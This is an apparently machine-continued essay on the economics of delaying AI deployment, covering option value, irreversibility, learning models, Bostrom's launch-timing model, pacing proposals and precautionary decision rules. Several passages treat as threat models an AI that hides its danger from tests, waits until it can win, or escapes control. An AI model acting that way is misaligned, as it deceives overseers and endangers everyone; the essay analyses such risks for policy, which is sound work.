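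This premium is never negative, but it can be too small to change the decision. If the test catches only 3% of dangerous systems, the premium is about 0.5 and waiting is worth 9.5, so the government should still go ahead. Fisher and Hanemann accuse another economist, A. Myrick Freeman, of confusing the premium with the overall advantage of waiting, which can be negative. They also warn against counting the premium twice, because an analysis that lets later decisions depend on later evidence already includes it.

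### If no warning will come

When d is 0, waiting is worth 9 and the government loses 1 by waiting. If nobody can detect a danger until it strikes, the government has no reason to wait for evidence, because none will arrive in time to use.

People who warn about AI therefore cannot combine two claims that often appear together: that a dangerous system would pass every test anyone will devise, and that society should pause until it knows whether the system is dangerous. If the first claim is true, waiting will not reveal the danger, but a delay could still be justified because it gives time to make systems safer. At a 10% prior, the hold was worth 14 when it prevented a quarter of catastrophes. If d is 0, all of its advantage over immediate approval comes from that safety gain.

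Few people hold the first claim absolutely. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no test beforehand is decisive, which is compatible with tests that catch some dangerous systems. If the tests available after a year caught one in five dangerous systems, waiting would be worth 12.4.

The share d should include only what the extra year adds. Repeating tests that dangerous systems already recognise would add very little. A new method, such as a better way of reading a model's internal states, could add a lot, and the government doesn't need to be confident of getting one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the year's research produces a method that catches 80% of dangerous systems, and a 90% chance that it produces nothing useful. Then d is 8%, just enough to justify the wait.

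People who expect a dangerous AI to show detectable signs of danger should therefore see more value in waiting than people who expect it to conceal them perfectly. This argument assumes that the signs appear while the system is still on hold, rather than only once people are using it.

### What a delay can make permanent

The calculation also assumes that the government can lift the hold after a year and lose only the 1 it paid. This may be false. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes in its account of quasi-option value that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, for instance when people invest in equipment with only one use. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* studies irreversible damage to the environment, which favours acting sooner, together with irreversible spending on a policy, which favours acting later or doing less.

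A temporary hold on AI could, among other lasting effects, become permanent because officials and companies get used to it. Suppose a permanent ban would be worth −1, in place of the result the test would have allowed. With a perfect test, the government should wait unless the chance of a permanent ban exceeds 59%. That limit falls to 41% with a test that catches half of dangerous systems, and to 6% with one that catches a tenth. A government that expects to learn little should therefore worry much more about a hold becoming permanent.

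A country or company that waits could also lose its lead. If there were an even chance that somebody else would release an equally dangerous system during the year, refusing this one would prevent only half as many catastrophes, so the test would have to catch about 12% of dangerous systems instead of 6%.

Finally, delay can allow irreversible harm. If the system would have led to new medical treatments, some patients will die waiting for them. These deaths count toward the total loss from the hold. If they raised that total from 1 to 5, the test would have to catch 29% of dangerous systems, and if they raised it above 17, no test would be good enough. The government should compare the losses from waiting with those from going ahead, because treating only one choice as irreversible would prejudge the decision.

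### When expecting to learn means less caution now

Even when little is lost by waiting, the prospect of better information does not always favour caution. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) examines how widely the irreversibility effect holds. It always holds for an all-or-nothing choice, because better information makes waiting more valuable but does not change the value of going ahead, which leaves nothing to decide later. More information can therefore turn a decision to go ahead into a decision to wait, but never the reverse.

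Many choices are matters of degree, such as how much computing power a company may use or how many customers it may serve. In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can turn farmland into highways but not highways back into farmland, and should pave less land now if better information is coming. In another, a firm must buy machinery before it knows the price of its product, and hires workers once it knows more. The prospect of better information might lead that firm to buy more machinery or less. Extra machines are a waste if the price turns out low, but they let the firm gain more from a high price, and better information helps it do so.

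Epstein found a condition that tells such cases apart. Let J(x, π) be the best result people can expect later if they take a step of size x now and come to hold beliefs π. Better information spreads those later beliefs out, since a good test moves people closer to certainty in one direction or the other. The thing to look at is how much a slightly larger step adds to J, and how that amount varies with π:

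- if it is a concave function of π, one that bends downwards, spreading the beliefs lowers its average, and people should take a smaller first step;
- if it is convex, bending upwards, they should take a larger one;
- if it is neither, the answer depends on what kind of information is coming.

*Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither the concave nor the convex condition, so Epstein's analysis did not settle whether expecting to learn was a reason to cut emissions sooner.

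Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, explain why the answer is unclear when harm builds up with use. If scientists are going to find out how bad the damage is, society can wait and then match its efforts to the problem, a strategy the three economists call "learn then act". But its future sacrifices then become harder to predict, and cautious people prepare for an uncertain future by giving up more now. In their model, the expectation of learning justifies earlier prevention only if the second effect is strong enough, which requires people's prudence to be more than twice their aversion to risk. (Prudence measures how much more people save when their future income becomes less certain.)

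For the type of preferences economists use most, this condition amounts to having a coefficient of risk aversion below 1. Jones's calculations about AI used coefficients of 1.01, 2 and 3. At any of those values, the prospect of scientific progress would be a reason for less prevention now.

Narain and colleagues think economists have made too much of such exceptions. They show that some of the published conditions for the irreversibility effect are sufficient but not necessary, so the effect can hold even when one of them fails. They discuss two cases where the effect does fail, but consider them special cases that are probably unimportant in practice. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007) also reports that the effect holds widely, but finds that it fails when people are very reluctant to trade consumption at one time for consumption at another.

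"Learn then act" depends on later restraint making up for earlier excess. A country that has emitted too much carbon dioxide can emit less in later years. Some harms from AI may be like this, for example a gradual decline in students' skills that schools could later reverse at some cost. But after a permanent loss of control, people would have no opportunity for restraint. The climate results are therefore a good reason not to use irreversibility to justify every restriction on AI, but they do little to weaken the argument where one step could end all later choices. A decision about degree can also include such a step without anyone knowing. A company that doubles the size of its model may be making an ordinary adjustment or passing the point after which correction is impossible.

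### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

All these results assume that information arrives regardless of what people decide. Learning by waiting means finding out about a technology as time passes, through research or experience elsewhere, while learning by doing means finding out by building and using more of it. Fisher and Hanemann called these independent and dependent learning. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, whereas biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants while the forest is still standing. If information comes only from development, the case for some development is stronger.

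The amount of development needed to learn something also matters. If one well reveals as much as a hundred, the company has a reason to drill one. A cautious step can also be informative. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* argues that people who doubt that humans are warming the planet should support lower emissions, because the climate's response would help to show who is right. Raising emissions would be informative too, but people could not undo it.

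For the invented system, both kinds of learning fit into one calculation. As before, let d be the share of dangerous systems that a test would catch after a year's wait. Let w be the share that would give a clear warning in use, early enough for the government to withdraw them and end up with 0 instead of −170. Going ahead now is then worth 27 − 17(1 − w). Waiting first, and then going ahead if the test finds nothing, is worth 26 − 17(1 − d)(1 − w), assuming that the two kinds of warning are independent. Waiting is better when

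d × (1 − w) > 1/17

| Dangerous systems that give a survivable warning in use (w) | Share the test must catch for waiting to pay (d) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% or more | no test is good enough |

Calling a danger "untestable" does not distinguish between d and w. If a danger gives no warning in use, w is 0, which strengthens the case for waiting because tests are the only protection. If it also gives no sign in tests, d is 0 as well, and waiting for evidence is pointless. Barak, like Barnett and colleagues, expects people to see and survive many failures before any that could be fatal, which implies a high w. Yudkowsky and Soares think people might not survive even one failure of a system capable of defeating them, which implies a w close to 0 for such systems. This disagreement affects the value of a delay more than any plausible dispute about how much is lost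 in each year of delay.

### What three models of learning assume about AI

Economists who have modeled this problem for AI give different advice mainly because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that learning comes with time. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster. If it does, the disaster comes at a random time, and each sector then using the technology suffers damage and may be unable to switch back.

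Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. If μ is the probability that the technology will eventually cause a disaster, and λ is the yearly rate at which such a disaster would arrive, the odds after t years without one are the original odds multiplied by e^(−λt). A sector should switch to the technology when its immediate gain is greater than μ × λ × η × the lasting loss, where η is the chance of being unable to switch back. The least vulnerable sectors should therefore switch first, and under reasonable conditions switching should start slowly and speed up as confidence grows.

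Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20% prior probability that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years before it arrives, and a 50% chance that a sector could not switch back. By their formula, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. In this model, a better technology should be introduced more slowly because the damage it can do grows along with its benefits, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

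In this model, people can discover the danger even if nobody is using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification because people may recognise many kinds of misuse before a technology is widely used, but they acknowledge that early adoption might add to the risk or help people learn. The assumption is much less suitable for an AI that would seize power once it could. As long as no system can take over, a year without a takeover has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the 20% should stay at 20%. Gradual adoption also limits the damage in the model because only sectors using the technology suffer, but an AI that took control while in use in only a few sectors might harm the others too.

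Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that people learn about harm only through adoption. The model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, people discover this in the first period with a probability equal to the extent of its adoption, so they learn nothing if nobody adopts it and know for certain by the second period if everybody does. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes the best level of adoption in the first period. An optimist here is someone who already expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

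| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
| By waiting | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists do not change |

With the figures of the invented case, and with both periods counting equally, a government that could not learn would accept a risk of up to 15%. If it learned by doing and could reverse adoption, it would accept up to 26%, because one bad period would be the price of finding out whether to continue. If it could not reverse adoption, then at 10% it should start with about 79% of full adoption instead of all of it. (These figures come from working out Gans's expected values afresh, because two of the solutions printed in the January 2024 manuscript appear to contain slips in the algebra.)

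Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and distinguishes them from catastrophic ones. The argument is persuasive for these non-catastrophic harms, because laboratory tests may miss problems that arise only when many people change their behaviour, and a regulator who sees real damage can respond to it. If a harm allows no recovery, the model's most important step fails, because there is no second period in which to use what people have learned. The model also assumes that the damage and the chance of a warning both rise steadily with adoption. But an AI system that waits until it can win might cause no damage and give no warning at 10% or 50% adoption, and then cause all the damage at once.

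*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. Greater scale and the passage of time both bring information, and the company may learn more than the regulator does. The company also gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure. The regulator doesn't know exactly how the company learns or exactly what it wants.

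Their solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology itself, given only its own information. The company may go slower than that but not faster. The regulator recalculates the limit as it learns more. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better guarantee in the worst case, across all the ways the company might learn and the assumed range of its preferences. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. Roughly, the proof works because the company wants expansion more than society does, so any evidence that makes the company want to slow down would make the regulator want to slow down too.

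This model is the closest of the three to the real problem, because governments don't know how much AI companies are learning. But the theorem gives only the form of the limit, and the regulator has to set its level using its own estimates of the danger, the damage, and how evidence will arrive. The model also fits a sudden and final catastrophe badly, because it assumes that damage grows smoothly with scale and that all the periods take place even if the technology is harmful.

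Koh and Sanguanmoo also think that, in hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments "seems premature", because more powerful systems have not done significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. They are right about how much people have learned, and this is a real success for learning by doing. But a lack of significant harm so far is weak evidence about a harm that becomes possible only at a level of ability no system has yet reached.

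In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) describe this trap for harms that come all at once, such as a pandemic or a market crash. As long as no disaster occurs, a company can grow steadily more optimistic, always just enough to justify continuing by its own standards but never enough by society's. They call this weak optimism and show that it can lead to losses of any size unless there is a firm upper limit on development. With such a limit, the company's growing confidence makes no difference, and the regulator raises the limit only in response to its own evidence.

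If neither waiting nor use at a safe scale would produce such evidence, the limit stays at the level based on the regulator's prior. In the invented case, ignoring any safety gain from the hold, the regulator would give full approval at 10% and none above 15%.

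## Working out how long a delay is worth its cost

A delay can lower a risk without revealing whether the risk was real. If researchers spend a year improving safeguards, they may prevent a catastrophe that no test would have predicted, without anyone knowing. In the hypothetical case, this safety gain alone justifies the one-year delay.

The government could also hold the system for longer. Suppose that every further year costs another 1 and turns a quarter of the remaining catastrophes into safe outcomes. At a 10% probability of catastrophe, a hold of n years is then worth, on average,

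30 − 20 × 0.75ⁿ − n

The net benefit of delay rises from 14 after one year to a peak of 20.4 after six. Another year of delay is worthwhile only while the remaining risk is above the break-even probability of 2%, and after six years that risk is 1.8%.

The right length of delay depends heavily on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. If each year of research removed only half as large a share of the risk as the year before, the government should end the delay after two years. If the first year removed less than 5% of the risk, the government should not delay at all.

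### Danger from standing still and danger from moving

The period of delay can itself be dangerous. State hazard is the danger per month of having a system of a given capability, for example because a model in use keeps getting chances to escape control. Step hazard is the danger of each advance in capability, since developers who train a stronger model do not yet know what it will do. Gan compares these to the dangers of mountaineering, where every day spent high up is risky and so is every stretch of the climb. In Gan's model of AI development, the danger at any moment is

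(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.7 to S halves the danger.

A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but the systems already in use remain dangerous, and the same steps follow when development resumes. Slower development spreads those steps over more months, so it leaves total step hazard unchanged and adds state hazard. Whether people end up safer depends mainly on what they do with the extra time.

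The invented case does not yet include state hazard, because nobody uses the new system during the hold. Suppose that older systems carry a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year until a safe successor replaces them. That adds almost 1 to the loss from each year of delay and reduces the best length for the hold from six years to four.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers heart surgery a better analogy for developing superintelligence than Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease runs a small risk of dying each day without an operation and a much larger risk during surgery. A better surgeon might become available later, but the patient might not live that long. About 170,000 people already die every day, and superintelligence might find ways to cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

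The simplest of Bostrom's models offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have an average of about 40 years left. If they could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

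That limit is much higher than Jones's, mainly because Jones assumed that AI would only halve the death rate. It also depends heavily on Bostrom's assumptions. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would fall from 97% to 33%. If people instead discounted future years at 3% a year, it would fall to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much.

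Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the present yearly death rate, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Let r be the rate at which research reduces the risk, which equals −ln(1 − g) if each year's work removes a share g of what remains. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

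(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The formula gives these results.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk at which to launch | Best wait if the risk starts at 10% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 9.4 years |
| 25% | 7.8% | 0.9 years | 6.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.0 years | 1.7 years |

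An early launch is better when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, waiting causes more deaths than it prevents, and if it removes 90%, a year or two of waiting is enough. A long wait makes sense only when progress is between these extremes and the initial risk is high.

With the same risk as in the invented case, 10% and falling by a quarter each year, the best wait in Bostrom's model is about 11 months instead of six years. The wait is shorter because each year of delay loses a larger share of what is at stake. In the invented case, a year of delay loses 1 compared with a possible loss of 200, or 0.5%. In Bostrom's model, about 2.5% of the people who might have benefited die each year.

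The figure of 1,400 years, which some readers have criticized as arbitrary, affects the 97% limit a good deal but hardly affects the timing. If people could expect to live a million years instead, the risk at which to launch in that example would rise only from 7.8% to 8.0%.

Discounting lengthens the best wait because it reduces the value of a very long life but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 11-month wait becomes 14 months. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best wait grows from 8.8 years to about 15. But if life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, that wait drops to about six years, and in the first example people should launch at once. When the improvement is large enough, discounting shortens the wait, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

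Bostrom also doubts that safety research will advance at a steady pace. Researchers can learn much more once they can study the actual system and use it to help with the work, though the easiest gains will soon run out. When Bostrom models this pattern, the best plan often includes a pause of months or a few years between building the system and releasing it. Bostrom summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends on people being able to study the finished system without letting it do harm. Bostrom accepts that the world may become more dangerous around that time, and finds that this would shorten the best pause.

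### Whose lives the calculation counts

These results count only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom acknowledges this, leaves future generations for later work, and adds that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, rejects this defence. Häggström expects Bostrom's paper to encourage people who want to rush, while Bostrom can always reply that the conclusions merely follow from an assumption. This worry about how people will use the paper is reasonable, but it is not evidence of a mistake in the paper.

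Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures people's gains in years and quality of life, which may not be what they want. Häggström suspects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Häggström also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. The surgical analogy is weak here, because surgeons normally need the patient's consent however good the odds are. Bostrom does allow for people who value each extra year less the more years they already have, which lengthens the optimal delays. But that adjustment doesn't account for any wish that humanity should continue after them.

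One reader tested the 97% figure more directly, using Bostrom's point that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The inequality therefore gives the same answer for a plan that would certainly kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call that plan monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to a 97% chance that everybody dies, because some people would certainly survive and could have descendants.

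Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on that basis would be misleading. He also suggested that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be worse than allowing technology to progress, even if the results are equally good. The killing would also leave people with very unequal lives, which some consider bad in itself.

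The first reply shows that the 97% figure is not a recommendation, but the reader's objection also applies to the later models. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the optimal launch in the timing model comes after 8.8 years, with a 32% chance of killing everyone. The other two replies appeal to moral considerations that none of the models include. If those considerations can rule out the killing, life expectancy cannot settle whether to accept the gamble either.

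Even modest concern for future people justifies a much longer delay. In the same example, people alive today can expect to live an average of 774 more years if they launch at the best time for themselves, which is after 8.8 years. If they would give up a tenth of those 774 years for later generations, they could wait about 22 years, which would halve the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

Bostrom argued in 2003 that if future people count as much as present ones, cutting the risk of extinction or permanent ruin by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a very long delay uses up only a small part of the time in which people could live good lives. If that time were a billion years, ten million years would be 1% of it. The two arguments are consistent, because Bostrom also said then that somebody concerned only with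 existing people would have to balance speed against safety.

If future generations count this much, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. Suppose this chance is 0.1% a year and a successful launch would remove it. If the risk from launching starts at 10% and falls by a quarter each year, people should wait nearly 12 years, until it is about 0.35%. With the same starting risk and rate of safety progress, the government in the invented case could justify a hold of 11 months, six years or 12 years, depending on how bad it thinks a year of delay is.

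### Proposals to slow down

In August 2026 the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario proposed ways for the US government to slow its own AI companies. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options:

- a temporary pause, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies publish;
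- a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier;
- a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month.

The AI Futures Project would prefer the ceiling if governments could run it competently. Outside assessors would have to estimate the danger in advance, because a single failure would be irreversible. The group acknowledges that 1% a month is enormous compared with aviation, where US rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It suspects that companies would struggle to meet even the 1% limit.

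A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the head of Anthropic also argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up (Amodei, 2026). Gan reports that Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety research and testing. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reports that the essay dismisses the 2023 call for a pause as premature. Amodei compares studying the models of that time to learn about the dangers of later ones to experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. This is close to Bostrom's reason for pausing late, which is that a month of research achieves more when researchers have the right system to study.

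### Whether a risk ceiling can meet a deadline

A country that slows down may fear that a rival will overtake it, so it will probably want a limit on the delay as well as on the danger. Gan models whether a government can promise both. The main uncertainty in this model is how much protection safety research provides, whereas Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit deals with uncertainty about how dangerous a technology is.

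Gan considers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Under the deadline, no stage can arrive more than 12 months late, so the period can last at most 30 months. The ceiling limits the danger to about 1.6% per company per month.

Without any safety knowledge, the final system's danger would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. If companies devoted all their computing power to safety research, and that research were as productive as Gan's central estimate, each halving would take about 2.9 months. The total would be 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 months. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the central estimate, no policy can both keep the danger under the ceiling and finish within the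 30 months.

Gan then describes a policy that would work if the research is at least 69% as productive as the central estimate. For the first year, companies use all their computing power for safety research. Their total computing power quadruples in that year, so they can then develop AI at the original pace with an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. If the research is exactly 69% as productive as the central estimate, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed under the central estimate. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have gotten from AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first 30 months.

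Several of the inputs are judgments that the AI Futures Project offered as an example:

- the 18 months of development at full speed;
- the 75% probability of catastrophe at that speed;
- a reduction to about 40% under a system of outside risk assessment;
- three leading companies;
- about a year for a rival to catch up if the leader stopped.

Gan calculated the central estimate of productivity from the fall to 40% by treating the assessment system as equivalent to a 12-month pause. The 8% is therefore an estimate of what a particular plan would achieve if the group's guesses were about right, not independent evidence that delay works.

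A low monthly ceiling can also seem safer than it is, because the risk accumulates. If the danger stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the total probability of catastrophe would be 77%. The policy's total is much lower because the danger is below the ceiling for most of that time. A government concerned about the total probability should limit it directly.

If safety research achieved nothing, some of the proposed measures would do harm by prolonging state hazard. In Gan's scenario, minimum shares of computing power would then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and the rule about older models would raise it by 16.8. An early pause could still help, because computing power would keep growing during the pause and companies would later pass more quickly through the stages at which their systems are most dangerous. Gan warns that this would not hold if going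 faster made each step disproportionately riskier, which is why many people fear a rush after a pause ends.

### When to pause, and for how long

Gan's scenario favours an earlier pause than Bostrom does. A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety research, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Each extra month of pausing then helps less as systems become more capable. If safety research keeps only its usual share of computing power, pausing after about month 16 makes things worse, because people would spend the pause with a system that is already too dangerous.

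This result assumes that everything researchers learn from early systems remains useful for later ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value over the period, and research becomes three times as productive, the best time to start the pause moves to month nine. Pausing then leaves a 27% risk, only slightly less than the 30% left by pausing at once. The best date depends on how well lessons from early systems apply to later ones, which is also what Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Barak about.

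Companies can also do more safety research without delaying capability research, by taking the computing power from customers. In a companion paper, Gan caps customers' loss of services at 11.5% of what they would have received during the period of rapid development. Within that limit, taking computing power only from customers comes within one percentage point of the best policy tested that also slows capability research. A government willing to impose only small sacrifices may therefore gain little from delay itself. Customers lose far more under the policy that leaves an 8% risk.

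The people calling for slower development disagree about how much time they need. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, rather than being fixed. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit on AI that improves itself among Amodei's principles for legislation. But Amodei regards a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, replies that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States has nowhere near that much of a lead over China, so Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

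Much of this disagreement is about the pace of safety research. Suppose the government in the invented case wanted to reduce its risk from 10% to 0.1%. If research removed a quarter of the remaining risk each year, this would take 16 years, and no country could do it alone within a one-year lead. Two years would be enough only if research removed 90% of the remaining risk each year. Better evidence about that rate would be useful even if it revealed nothing about whether the system is dangerous. In Gan's scenario, a government that could rule out research productivity below the central estimate could keep both promises while customers gave up 4.1% of five-year services instead of 13%.

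## Choosing a decision rule when the probability cannot be trusted

Every calculation so far has used at least a rough probability of catastrophe. The advisers based their range of 2% to 18% mostly on judgement, and a government might doubt that the true figure lies inside it. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, notes that cost-benefit analysis works when analysts can quantify probabilities with reasonable confidence. Farber gives runaway AI as an example of a catastrophe for which they often can't, but leaving it out of the analysis could seriously skew the results.

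Economists call it risk when people know the probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, when people know what could happen but not how likely it is. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein borrows an example from Jon Elster. A political scientist could be pressed into giving a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but hardly anyone would act on the number. People who are just as unwilling to act on probability estimates of AI catastrophe need a decision rule that doesn't use them.

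### The precautionary principle and its parts

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces its appeal to cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of a link to lung disease until it was too late to prevent severe damage.

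The Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains the most quoted version of the precautionary principle. When the environment faces serious or irreversible damage, states may not treat scientific uncertainty as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" against it. A government can still decline to act because a measure would cost too much or achieve too little.

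A more demanding version of the precautionary principle came from the 1998 Wingspread conference, a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. Under their statement, people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established some of the causes and effects. The proponent of the activity "should bear the burden of proof". The statement also calls for a democratic process that examines every alternative, including doing nothing.

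The philosopher Daniel Steel divides each such rule into a harm threshold, a knowledge threshold and a remedy. The table applies this division to Rio, Wingspread and two stricter rules. Sunstein described the "strong" version to criticise it. The philosopher Martin Peterson proposed the filter in 2003.

| Version | How bad the harm must be | How much evidence is enough | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
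| Rio | Serious or irreversible | Less than full scientific certainty | No postponing of cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty |
| Wingspread | Any threat to health or the environment | Some causes and effects may be unproven | Precautions, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| "Strong" version | Any possible risk to health, safety or the environment | Speculation | Regulation, even at high cost |
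| Peterson's filter | Worse than some fixed level | Any probability above zero | Removal of the option from the list |

In the invented case, a government that follows the Rio Declaration cannot reject the one-year hold just because nobody has proved the system dangerous. Peterson's filter would rule out both immediate approval and the hold, since either could end in catastrophe, and leave refusal as the only option.

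Under Wingspread, the developer would have to show that the system is safe, and the result depends on the standard of proof. Defenders of the principle usually mean a standard short of certainty. Suppose the developer has to bring the probability of danger below 2%. One clean result from a test that catches 90% of dangerous systems would be enough, because it would lower the advisers' estimate from 10% to 1.1%. But if dangerous systems can recognise and pass every available test, no number of clean results would be enough, and the requirement would amount to a ban until someone invented a better test.

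Placing the burden of proof on developers also gives them a reason to look for evidence. If the law treats a product as safe until someone proves otherwise, a company may prefer not to investigate. This matters for AI because companies know much more than governments about what happens during development.

The debate about AI suggests that not everybody accepts even weak versions of the precautionary principle such as Rio, which Sunstein has called trivial because he thinks everybody already does. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a critic who argues that any regulation aimed at AI's existential threat should wait until regulators know more. Rio excludes that argument if its only basis is that the danger is unproven. It still allows the argument that the danger is too improbable, or the proposed measure too expensive, to justify acting now.

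### What each rule recommends

Since the Rio Declaration doesn't specify which option a government should choose, philosophers have looked for a more exact rule. One candidate is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Another is minimax regret, which means working out how far each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, then choosing the one with the smallest maximum shortfall.

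| Option | If the system is safe | If the system is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve now | 30 | −170 | 170 |
| Hold for a year | 29 | −121 | 121 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 30 |

(The −121 is an average, because the hold makes a quarter of dangerous systems safe.)

Under maximin, the government should never build the system, because the worst result of refusing is 0. Minimax regret gives the same answer. The government's maximum regret is 30 if it refuses, which is the gain it would have missed from a safe system, compared with 121 for a hold and 170 for immediate approval.

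Under expected value, the best option depends on the probability. At the advisers' 10%, it is the hold. At 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for extinction, it is immediate approval, which is worth about 29.2 on average, compared with 28.4 for the hold. Switching from expected value to maximin changes the government's choice to permanent refusal under either prior, so the choice of rule can matter as much as the prior. Refusal is worth less on average than the best option under expected value, by 14 if the probability is 10% and by about 29 if it is 0.38%.

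Minimax regret takes some account of lost benefits, so it doesn't always favour refusal. If a safe system were worth 120 instead of 30, the largest regret from refusing would be 120 and the largest from the hold would be 98.5. The government should then choose the hold under minimax regret, but still refuse under maximin.

An old alternative is to treat all possibilities as equally likely when nothing is known about their probabilities. With one safe and one dangerous possibility, this gives a 50% chance of catastrophe, and the government should refuse. Sunstein calls the method essentially arbitrary. If the advisers described nine ways for the system to be safe and one for it to be dangerous, the same method would give 10% and favour the hold.

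A better compromise is to keep the range and assume the worst probability within it. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* calls the attitude behind this rule ambiguity aversion, meaning that people who cannot settle on exact probabilities decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. At 18%, the top of the advisers' range, the hold is worth 2 on average, refusal 0 and immediate approval −6. A government with this attitude should therefore choose the hold, which also has the highest expected value everywhere else in the range. If the range went up to 20%, the hold would be worth −1 at the top and the government should refuse. So the upper end of the range needs especially careful checking.

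The same paper distinguishes ambiguity aversion from risk avoidance, the idea that worse scenarios deserve more attention simply because they are worse. Someone who favours maximin because of risk avoidance is not responding to a lack of evidence, so better evidence would give them no reason to abandon it.

### When maximin is reasonable

Maximin is a bad rule for most decisions. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Under maximin, people should take the first because its worst outcome is better, even if they know the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

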